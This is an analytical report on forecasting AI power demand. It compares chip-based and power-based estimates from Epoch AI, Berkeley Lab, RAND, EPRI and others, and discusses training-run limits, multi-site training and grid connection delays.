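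TSMC's packaging capacity did roughly double from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI collected industry estimates of about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily between those dates, TSMC could have packaged about 645,000 wafers in 2025, very close to twice de Vries-Gao's figure for 2024.

Most of the excess over Epoch's count comes from wafers used by companies other than Nvidia and AMD. Extended to 2025, de Vries-Gao's method gives about 7 GW of rated power for these companies, while Epoch has only 3.2 GW for Google and Amazon. Wafers allocated to custom chips apparently yield much less rated power than wafers allocated to Nvidia. For Nvidia and AMD, the method gives about 9.3 GW, against 7.9 GW in Epoch's sales data. This smaller gap is mostly due to timing, because packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip is sold, and at the end of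 2025, eight weeks of output was roughly 12% of all the wafers packaged since the start of 2023.

Packaging data are therefore good for estimating the total power rating of Nvidia's chips several months before they start running. They are less reliable for the whole industry unless the forecaster knows which chips each customer makes with its share of packaging capacity.

### From chip shipments to US electricity use

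Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory starts one step later, with shipments. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, use figures from the market-research firm IDC, which counts about 7 million accelerators in 2024 and forecasts 19 million in 2030. They assume that AI servers last five years on average, which gives the number in service each year, and then estimate the average power of each kind:

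average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Finally, they add conventional servers, storage, networking and building overhead. The resulting estimate of US data centre electricity use is 192 million MWh in 2024 (22 GW on average) and 649 million MWh in 2030 (74 GW on average).

The result depends heavily on chip utilisation. Smith and colleagues assume that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. For 2030, they assume utilisation of 80% for training and 20% for inference, and expect inference to account for about 80% of AI server power. Average utilisation is therefore 32%, and the average draw can't exceed about 46% of rated power, far below the 65% that de Vries-Gao assumes. If idle power and inference utilisation were both 30%, the same servers would use 782 million MWh. By comparison, reducing accelerator shipments by 15% lowers the estimate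 to 578 million MWh.

To convert energy into grid capacity, Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use half of their interconnection capacity on average, which gives 148 GW in 2030. They say this share isn't well documented. At 60%, the same electricity use would require 124 GW.

Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report is a partial check on its new one. The new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the old range, mainly because analysts had revised GPU shipments downwards and because the lab now thinks inference servers are less busy. The new central forecast for 2028 is in the middle of the old range, although the shipment forecasts behind it changed a great deal. IDC cut its unit forecasts for 2030 by as much as half, while its revenue forecasts rose, because makers were moving to fewer but more powerful chips. A forecaster who had updated only the number of chips would have wrongly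 cut their forecast of AI's power needs by as much as half. IDC now forecasts high-end GPUs in B300-equivalents, based on the amount of silicon in them, which should track power better.

Even recent forecasts can differ widely. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and got about 430 million MWh for 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's forecast. The lab attributes the difference to assumptions about shipments. It probably overestimates how much electricity custom accelerators will use in the United States, because it assumes they all go there, although Google also offers TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

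### Testing utility forecasts against chip supply

London Economics International, a consultancy working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, concluded from chip supply that US utilities' forecasts of data-centre power demand were unrealistic. It added up forecasts covering 77% of the US power sector and found growth of 57 GW between 2025 and 2030. It estimated that all the AI chips made in the world over those six years would need 63 GW. To meet the forecasts, the United States would have to buy 90% of those chips, although it had less than half of the world's data-centre capacity.

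This was a sensible test, but the estimate of chip supply was much too low. London Economics started with 3.85 million data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023 and assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% a year after that. It considered these rates generous because they came from the high end of forecasts for the semiconductor industry. But AI chip shipments can grow much faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output, and TSMC's packaging capacity more than doubled in 2024.

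The starting figure also left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. London Economics expected world production of 7.9 million AI chips a year by 2030, while Smith and colleagues expect 19 million to be shipped for US data centres alone.

London Economics also assumed too little power per chip, about 1,500 W in 2025 and 1,750 W in 2030. The 2025 figure seems to describe an H100. Dividing its 700 W by the 59% of power assumed to go to computing, then multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 and adding two years of 3% growth, gives 1,510 W. A Blackwell chip needs about twice that, partly because it contains two processor dies instead of one.

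Together, these assumptions imply that the AI chips made worldwide in 2026 would need less than 9 GW. The chips Nvidia alone sold in the year to October 2026 need 16 to 18 GW of facility power.

With a better estimate of chip supply, the utilities' total no longer looks impossible. Berkeley Lab's forecast implies that US data centres' average draw will grow by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030. That is similar to the utilities' 57 GW, though the comparison isn't exact because the utilities' figure covers only part of the country and probably refers to peak demand.

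London Economics has better evidence for distrusting an individual utility's forecast, and it doesn't depend on chip supply. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, most requests have no signed contract, and utilities can profit from building more. E3 (2025), an energy consultancy, reports that Georgia Power's expected additions from large customers fell by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025 as projects dropped out.

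### Extrapolating chip growth to 2030

*How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), by the US research organisation RAND, gives the largest of the chip-based projections. It projected that AI data centres could need an additional 10 GW in 2025, and a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. ITU gives the same projection and states that it depends on chip supply continuing to grow exponentially. From ITU's figure of 21 GW for 2025, the total would grow 80% a year until 2027 and 69% a year from then to 2030.

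So far, RAND's projection looks slightly low, if anything. Chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, or 22 to 27 GW after allowing one or two quarters for installation. Chips sold by October 2026 need roughly 42 GW of IT power, which corresponds to 51 to 59 GW of facility power. At the past year's pace, chip sales would pass 68 GW well before the end of 2027.

The 2030 figure is much harder to believe. Growth of 69% a year would add 47 GW in 2028, 79 GW in 2029 and 133 GW in 2030. At $35–60 billion per gigawatt, the sites added in 2030 alone would cost $4.7–8 trillion, about four to six times the total capital spending Nvidia expects from the five largest cloud companies in 2027. Packaging capacity is also growing more slowly. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up 43% in a year, compared with growth of 87%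 in 2025.

Other projections for 2030 are much lower than RAND's 327 GW. Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible, and IFP projects growth of more than 130 GW, which would also leave the total far below 327 GW. RAND's figure is best read as the power AI would need if chip supply kept growing at its recent rate. It doesn't show that anyone could supply the power or pay for the chips.

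### When each inference is valid

Chips and power both set an upper limit, and the lower of the two applies:

chips running = the smaller of (chips available) and (power capacity ÷ power per chip)

With 15 GW available and 7 million chips on offer, power is the limit. A forecaster who multiplied the 7 million chips by 3 kW would overestimate the capacity in use by 6 GW. If the factories could make only 4 million chips, those chips would need 12 GW, and a forecaster who divided 15 GW by 3 kW would overestimate the number of chips by 1 million.

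A forecaster can estimate chip sales from power capacity when power is scarcer than chips and the capacity estimate covers everywhere the chips could go. The estimate also has to allow for chips being retired or waiting to be installed, which matters most over periods of a year or less. If chips are scarcer and buyers have somewhere to put them, the forecaster can instead estimate power use from chip supply. Berkeley Lab doesn't model limits on grid power, so its forecast shows how much electricity the expected chips would use if they could all be connected.

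Combining the two methods is useful only if the estimates of chips and power come from separate evidence. Suppose one analyst uses plans for 15 GW of new sites to forecast sales of 5 million chips. A second analyst multiplies that sales forecast by 3 kW per chip and reports that AI will need 15 GW. The second result doesn't confirm the first, because it is the original power figure converted back. If developers bring only 10 GW online, both forecasts will be wrong by the same proportion.

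In published work, the loop is usually longer and harder to spot. SemiAnalysis bases its US demand forecast on a building-by-building model supported by its forecast of chip shipments. Its *Energy Model* then converts the data-centre forecast into demand for power equipment. If turbine makers expanded because of this projected demand, an analyst might cite their expansion as evidence that there will be enough power for the chips. The evidence for the chip shipments would still be the original forecast, even though the turbines were real.

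SemiAnalysis has independent evidence for chip supply and power capacity, since permits and satellite images don't depend on chip sales. But it also reconciles the parts of its model with each other, which makes their agreement a weaker check. A better check is to estimate chips from packaging wafers and company revenue, estimate capacity from the equipment at each site, and compare the two before adjusting either. If the chips need 6 GW more than the sites can supply, 2 million chips may be in storage, analysts may have missed some sites, or each chip may need less power than they assumed.

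## Limiting the largest training run by power

Forecasters also use power to limit the size of a single training run. All the chips in a run have to work at the same time, so the run can't need more power than its developer can gather. The estimate takes three numbers:

total AI capacity × one developer's share × fraction used for the run = power for the largest run

Compute per watt and the length of the run then convert that power into FLOP.

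*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, contains the fullest calculation of this kind. It examines whether the computation used in the largest training runs, which had been growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate to the end of the decade.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI started with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 1,700 W each, the GPUs needed 27 MW of facility power. Six more years of growth at 4.1× a year would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch expected three changes to keep power from growing as fast as compute.

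| Change by 2030 | Yearly rate | Reduction in power |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 28% | 4× |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | one-time | 2× |
| Longer training runs | 20% | 3× |
| All three | – | 24× |

A run 5,000 times larger would therefore need only about 200 times the power, or 6 GW. Much of the saving comes from assuming a run three times as long as the 72 days Meta spent training Llama, or about seven months. If the 2030 run also took 72 days, it would need about 17 GW.

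To find out whether one developer could get 6 GW, Epoch AI estimated the total power capacity of US data centres and subtracted the part needed for non-AI work. US data centres drew a little over 20 GW on average, probably 40–60% of their capacity, so it estimated their capacity at about 40 GW. With 15% growth a year, capacity would reach 90 GW by 2030. AI accounted for about 3 GW of the 40 GW. The other 37 GW would grow 8% a year to about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI.

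Epoch then assumed that the company with the most AI chips would have 33% of this capacity and could put 80% of its share into one run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW, slightly more than the 6 GW the run would need.

The 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to their growth rates. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 60 GW. With 10% growth, it would get only 12 GW. Epoch considered anything from 10% to 30% achievable, which helps explain its wide 80% interval for the largest run, 2 to 45 GW. The top of that interval exceeds Epoch's central forecast for all US AI capacity. Even if one developer could use 40% of national AI capacity for a single run, a 45 GW run would require a national total above 110 GW.

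In FLOP, the interval is even wider, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰, partly because Epoch assumed the run could last between two and nine months.

### Why power came out as the first limit

Epoch AI made similar estimates for chip production, training data and the delays that arise when chips exchange results.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, FLOP (80% interval) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
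| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch's range for the largest possible training run is lowest under the power limit and next lowest under the chip limit. In its central case for chips, one developer could train on 100 million H100-equivalents. Even if they were all as energy-efficient as the chips Epoch expected in 2030, they would need about 43 GW, more than five times the 8 GW in its central case for power.

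This ranking depends on a cautious assumption about supply. Epoch AI assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, because new transmission lines take about ten years and grid connections about five. But it thought that power might be easier to expand than chip production. Developers could build gas plants in under two years, and it estimated that power in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the GPUs. So the calculation shows that power would be the first limit if developers had only the forecast supply, but it doesn't cover the case where they pay for more.

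### Two other forecasts

A year later, Epoch researchers wrote EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) under contract to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. They forecast that the largest run would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. This is only a forecast of demand, and they warned that even 10 GW might not be feasible. The growth rate comes from a simple division:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

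EPRI puts annual growth at 4.2× for training computation, 33–52% for efficiency, and 10–20% for the length of runs. Random draws from these ranges, with some uncertainty added to the 4.2×, give median power growth of 2.6× a year (80% interval 2.2× to 2.9×), compared with a historical rate of 2.2×.

Growth speeds up in this forecast mainly because runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate of 26–50% a year. Many already last about 100 days, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and algorithms and finished at the same time. But developers may respond by accepting slower growth in computation instead of building larger clusters. EPRI acknowledges this possibility, which is a good reason to give more weight to the lower half of the range.

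The forecast also depends on the starting point. EPRI describes it as around 100 MW in early 2025, but the 4–16 GW range corresponds to about 80 MW, the value on its fitted trend line. The largest known run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, used about 150 MW. Applying the same growth rates to 150 MW would give 8–31 GW in 2030.

Data on computing clusters lead to a similar figure. Epoch AI found that the power requirements of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year, with the record rising from 13 MW in January 2019, for the US government's Summit, to 280 MW for xAI's Colossus. At that rate, the largest would need 9 GW in 2030, five doublings from 280 MW. All these estimates come from the same organisation and share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

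Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more aggressive forecast in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
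| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion |

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster for 2030 would use more than 20% of US electricity production, and about 17 times the 6 GW that Epoch calculated for a training run that follows the trend. Most of the difference comes from the number of chips. Epoch's run would need about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, while Aschenbrenner's cluster has 100 million. The rest comes from power use per chip. Every row of Aschenbrenner's table works out to 1 kW per H100-equivalent, with no improvement in efficiency over time, while Epoch's figures imply less than 0.4 kW by 2030.

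The cost and power figures in the last row are also inconsistent. A trillion dollars for 100 GW is $10 billion per gigawatt, but a complete site costs $35–60 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $1 trillion would pay for 17 to 29 GW, and 100 GW would cost $3.5–6 trillion.

### How the totals have held up

The capacity figures behind these forecasts can't be compared directly. The 3 GW that Epoch AI used for the end of 2023 is the facility power of North American sites that SemiAnalysis classified as AI data centres. The 30 GW for 2030 covers only the United States. The 5 GW that EPRI gave for the United States in 2025 is half of an assumed world total of 10 GW, based on sources whose figures don't all include cooling and electrical losses. The 30 GW for all chips sold by the end of 2025 is a world total that includes uninstalled chips.

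The first two rows of the table below apply each forecast's growth rate to its starting value. The last row converts chip sales to the same scope as the forecasts. It leaves out the most recent quarter's chips, uses a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, and assigns half of the world total to the United States.

| US AI capacity, GW of facility power | End of 2025 | October 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 6.5 | 9 | 30 |
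| EPRI, 2025 | 8 | 12–13 | over 50 |
| Estimate from chip sales | 11–13 | 21–25 | – |

By this estimate, the United States has more than twice the AI capacity that the 2024 forecast implied for October 2026, and should pass 30 GW in 2027. It may already have passed 30 GW. EPRI cites a dataset of large AI clusters in which the United States has 75% of the computing power, and that share would put the October figure at 32 to 37 GW.

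Some of the gap comes from scope, since a count of chips includes those in ordinary data centres, which a count of AI data centres leaves out. But the growth rate in the 2024 forecast, only 47% a year, was also clearly too slow. EPRI's rate of 60–70% looks better, and its main error was probably the starting point. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, put the capacity needed for Nvidia's chips alone at slightly over 10 GW at the end of 2024, so the world total must have been well above the 10 GW that EPRI assumed for 2025.

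Newer data would also raise the estimate for the largest run. Berkeley Lab estimates 124 to 148 GW for US data centres in 2030, well above Epoch's 90 GW. If the grid can supply that much and other uses still take 60 GW, 64 to 88 GW is left for AI, and the largest run's 26% share would be 17 to 23 GW.

### How the forecasts for the largest run have held up

Developers rarely publish how much power a training run used, so the forecasts are easier to check against data centers. In June, Colossus 2 matched Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 on computing power, IT power and estimated cost. His forecasts for later years probably include too much power per chip. Epoch's projections for Meta's Hyperion campus in 2028 suggest about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 10 million H100-equivalents he forecasts would need 4.4 GW instead of 10 GW.

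EPRI's range implies that the largest run would need 260 to 400 MW in mid-2026. Colossus 2 had about 1,320 MW of facility power by then, so a run using a third of the site would have exceeded that range. Nobody outside the company knows whether any run used that much. A site can train several models or serve users, and according to Epoch AI, Anthropic is renting part of Colossus 2.

The largest site, Colossus 2, could support a run far above the trend. At 35% of its 8-bit peak for 100 days, it would deliver about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Two years of growth at 4.1× a year from Llama 3.1 would require only 6 × 10²⁶. One year of growth at that rate from Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was the largest known run in October 2025, would require 2 × 10²⁷. So the power available at one site wasn't what kept training runs on trend in mid-2026. A developer that wanted a larger run would have had to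 take chips away from other work.

### Training across several sites

The power available at a single site may still limit the largest training run later in the decade. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest campuses to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centres with a combined 5 GW of grid connections, and Epoch thought this might grow to 10 GW. A single 10 GW campus would need as much power as all the region's data centres after that growth.

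Developers can avoid this limit by splitting a run among several sites. In data parallelism, each site keeps a copy of the model, processes part of each batch of training data, and calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the model's parameters. The sites combine their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and start the next batch. They have to communicate only once per batch, but none can update its copy until the combined gradient arrives.

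Epoch AI worked through an example with 10 GW spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GB200 GPUs in total, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training takes about 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch wanted communication to add no more than 5% to the time per batch, or about 240 milliseconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. Sending the gradients takes about another 200 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.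 The total is about 224 milliseconds, just within Epoch's limit.

The network would cost about $410 million, a trivial amount next to the roughly $90 billion for building the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of GPUs.

The batch size is a weaker part of the argument. Epoch extrapolated the 1.1 billion tokens from published research on how large a batch can get before training becomes inefficient. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches that small, the sites would have to exchange gradients every 0.27 seconds. Unless they could keep computing while they communicated, a 220-millisecond exchange would make the run about 80% longer. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but the 24-millisecond delay alone would still add about 9%.

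However, this tests the kind of training that is hardest to split up. Developers now put more of their computation into generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Both are easier to divide among sites. Developers also have some experience with multi-site training. EPRI notes that Google trained Gemini 1.5 at data centres in several metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites 1,000 km apart.

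All of this relies on private, high-capacity links between large data centres. Training over the ordinary internet is much harder, since a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI considers internet training technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that anyone will assemble enough computers for it this decade.

Developers still have reasons to prefer one campus. Linking several sites adds points of failure, and a cable across several states needs many permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that require more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can at single sites and to split runs across sites mainly when they need more than 10 GW. The developer Crusoe says its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

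Multi-site training could raise the limit several times over, because even the largest sites hold only a small part of the world's computing power. In late 2025, the 13 large US sites in Epoch AI's database together held about 15% of it. A training run would still be limited by the total computing power available to its developer. OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 was more than three times that of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, so by linking its sites it could have run a training job three times as large as New Carlisle could support.

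### One developer's share

The 26% share that Epoch AI assumed for the largest run is the weakest part of its calculation. Its first component, a 33% share for one company, is based on an estimate of who owned AI chips at the start of 2024. Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million.

However, a company that owns chips may not use them all for its own models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google still owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%, and the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half of the world total.

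These are shares of a world total, whereas the 2024 calculation applied its 33% to US capacity. If half of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and all of OpenAI's is there, OpenAI has 20–30% of the US total, a little below 33%.

The second component, the 80% of a developer's capacity that goes into one run, is harder to defend. Epoch AI assumed that a lab would spend about as much computation on using a model as it had on training it. If training grows fourfold a year, a lab that used one unit of computation to train last year's model now needs one unit to run that model and four to train the next. Training then gets 80% of the total. But this calculation leaves out research experiments and assumes that all training goes into one model.

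In practice, AI companies appear to use much of their computing capacity for inference and research. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI described AI power use in general as split about equally among training, experiments and inference. If only a third of the leading company's capacity went into its largest run, the 2024 forecast of 8 GW for that run would drop to about 3.3 GW.

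The forecast's two main errors may therefore offset each other. Total AI capacity is growing much faster than Epoch expected, but the largest run will probably get a much smaller share of it. If the total were 60 GW in 2030 and the largest run got 13%, that run would still have about 8 GW, and the forecast would look accurate even though both assumptions were wrong.

So far no run has come close to using 26% of US AI capacity. Llama 3.1's 27 MW was less than 1%. Grok 3's 150 MW was 3% of the 5 GW that EPRI assumed for the United States, and a smaller share if that figure was too low. The largest run has therefore had a lot of room to grow faster than total capacity, and EPRI's forecasts depend on that room. In its central case, the largest run grows 2.6× a year while total capacity grows 1.6× to 1.7×. By 2030, the run would use about a sixth of US AI capacity. At the same rates, it would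 pass 26% in about 2031 and need all US AI capacity by about 2034.

Epoch AI makes the same point about whole companies. Suppose the top two labs start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% in five. Less than a year after that, they would need more computing power than the world has.

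For now, the leading labs have room to grow. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW and OpenAI uses a third of it for one run, the run would reach 4 GW, the bottom of EPRI's range for 2030, more than two years early. Labs can also take over existing capacity, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 and gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had been using.

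This kind of growth stops when the largest labs have most of the world's capacity. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as total capacity, unless a lab diverts capacity from inference and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4× annual growth in compute would then require AI capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If total capacity grew 65% a year, a tenfold increase in the power of the largest run would take 4.6 years. At EPRI's central growth rate, it would take 2.4 years.

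## Whether power is the binding constraint

Power is the binding constraint on AI computing when more electricity would add running compute but more of any other input, such as chips, buildings or money, would not. A forecaster can test this by comparing how much running compute one more gigawatt of energised capacity would add with how much one more shipment of chips would add.

Power can be the binding constraint for one company but not for another. Suppose a company has 333,000 Blackwell GPUs in a warehouse and nowhere to run them. Another gigawatt of facility power would let it run them all, adding about 840,000 H100-equivalents, while buying more chips would add no usable compute. A company with a powered but empty building needs chips instead.

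The test is stricter for the world than for a single company. If the first company fills its new gigawatt with chips that a rival would otherwise have installed, the world's running compute stays the same. Extra power raises the total only if the chips would otherwise have sat idle or if chipmakers can produce more.

Comparing growth rates is a poor substitute for this test, because an input can grow slowly and still be plentiful. A Stanford course page labels energy the current bottleneck and lists energy capacity as growing 15% a year, compared with 45% for chip production. But US data centres used only 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, so AI's electricity use can grow faster than the total supply for years by taking a larger share of it.

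A shortage of power can take three forms, which lead to different forecasts. The first is a hard ceiling, where nobody can add another gigawatt before a certain date at any price. The second is a delay. If capacity would otherwise double every year, a fixed six-month delay in getting power leaves it 29% lower on any given date, but capacity still doubles every year. If the delay also lengthens by a month each year, capacity takes 13 months to double and grows about 90% a year. The third is a higher price. Electricity is about 7% of the annual cost of a Blackwell site, so tripling its price would raise that cost by 14%, and a fixed budget would buy about 12% less computing.

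### The case for power

In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) argue that power is the binding constraint. Their main evidence is that developers choose sites by "speed-to-power", the time it takes to get electricity to a site, and care much less about the price of power or land. For its first data centre in Memphis, for example, xAI rented portable gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. McGeady and colleagues also wrote that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had, though they gave no count of idle chips.

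Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the same problem in late 2025. He said Microsoft had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. By his account, more chips wouldn't have increased Microsoft's running compute. But a grid connection alone wouldn't have either, because Microsoft also needed the buildings.

McGeady and colleagues attribute the shortage to changes in the US power supply. Generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but grid planners count only the share of a plant's capacity that they expect to be available when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. McGeady and colleagues apply PJM's rates to the whole country and find that this effective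 capacity has stagnated and may have fallen. They conclude that each new gigawatt of data-centre demand needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but can't connect new users and power plants fast enough. Before a grid operator connects anything large, it studies how the project would change power flows, and the developer may then have to wait for new lines or substations. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. If an earlier applicant withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for later applicants.

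Data centres seeking to connect to the Texas grid totalled 143.5 GW in October 2025, above the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. But across the country, developers have withdrawn 72% of connection requests made since 2000. If the Texas data centres drop out at the same rate, about 40 GW will remain, nearly half the record demand.

Developers who avoid the grid by building gas plants still have to wait for turbines. McGeady and colleagues expected that a gas plant whose developer ordered equipment in early 2025 would not run until 2030 or later. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports quoted waits of four to seven years for new turbines. So the wait doesn't seem to have shortened between March 2025 and November 2026, even though turbine makers were expanding.

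### Why gigawatt sites still open in two years

Despite waits like these, the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 roughly tripled its facility power, to 1 GW, in about eight months or less.

Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI starts measuring at the first visible land clearing, and a developer may have spent years securing a connection before then. Epoch measures from that point to the first sign of operation, and then to 1 GW of facility power. Its dates are also approximate. It assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, unless the cooling or power equipment is late.

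The other part is selection, because Epoch tracks sites that developers have started to build, which are mostly those where they could get power quickly or generate their own. Its build times therefore reflect how fast a determined developer can build, rather than how long an ordinary applicant waits in the queues.

Transmission lines take the longest to build. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts construction time at four to eight years in advanced economies, and cites an estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide for 2030.

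| What the developer needs | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centre, from land clearing to first operation | under 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | 2 years (assumed) | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Transformer | more than 3 years | Tomales Bay Capital |
| Grid connection, US regional medians for power plants | 2.5–5 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Grid connection for a data centre in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | McGeady and colleagues |
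| New gas turbine | 4–7 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | Wu and colleagues |

Newkirk and colleagues use the regional medians for power plants as a proxy for how long data centres wait. The 55-month figure in Works in Progress is also for power plants. Data centres may wait for more or less time than these figures suggest.

### The case against power

In its December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI accepted that developers struggle to get power but expected this to delay their projects by months rather than years. It assumed an aggressive 100 GW of US AI demand by 2030 and examined where the electricity could come from.

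Epoch first points out that real US electricity prices were flat during the decades when supply barely grew. This suggests that buyers didn't want more electricity, whereas many people take the slow growth as proof that the country can't build. McGeady and colleagues, perhaps unintentionally, support Epoch's view when they note that the United States added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005.

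Prices have since started to rise in some places. PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure future generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. The increase is consistent with a shortage in which buyers can still outbid one another, and with Epoch's view that AI companies will pay whatever power costs.

They have good reason to. The estimate used earlier for stored chips was $9,600 a year for each unused GPU, so leaving idle the 333,000 Blackwells that 1 GW could power would cost $3.2 billion a year. That is about 36 cents for each kilowatt-hour that 1 GW can deliver in a year, more than four times the industrial price in Epoch's cost model. A company with idle chips would be better off paying up to that much extra for power than waiting, provided someone can deliver the power in time.

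GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW of gas turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens plans 22 GW a year until 2027 and more than 30 GW from 2028. Together they would make roughly 245 GW from 2026 to 2030, not counting Mitsubishi, the third large maker. However, US customers provide only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If the turbines follow the same split, about 70 GW will go to the United States. Grid planners would count on about 80% of that, or 57 GW, at peak demand, and AI would have to share it with every other user. For gas to cover most of Epoch's 100 GW, AI companies would have to outbid foreign buyers or pay for more factories.

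Epoch also points to smaller turbines derived from jet engines. They can cost over 50% more than a large plant but take only 18 to 24 months from order to operation. That estimate may already be out of date, since Newkirk and colleagues, writing 11 months later, use 36 months as the fastest delivery time any manufacturer has reported. xAI avoided the wait by renting turbines and importing a used plant. Other companies can do the same only while rental turbines and used plants are available.

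**Solar with batteries.** If the United States keeps installing 40 GW of solar a year, it will add 200 GW in five years. Epoch divides this by five to account for night and bad weather, leaving 40 GW. Solar panels aren't scarce and can power a site off-grid, but 2 GW of solar covers an area about the size of Manhattan. When Epoch wrote, it knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre powered mainly by solar.

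**Flexible demand.** Grid operators build enough capacity for the few hours of the year when demand peaks. In 2024, 42% of the Texas grid's capacity was unused half the time. Epoch cites a study finding that the US grid could take on another 76 GW of data centres if those data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, or 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. The 0.25% cut would come from partial reductions spread over about 85 hours.

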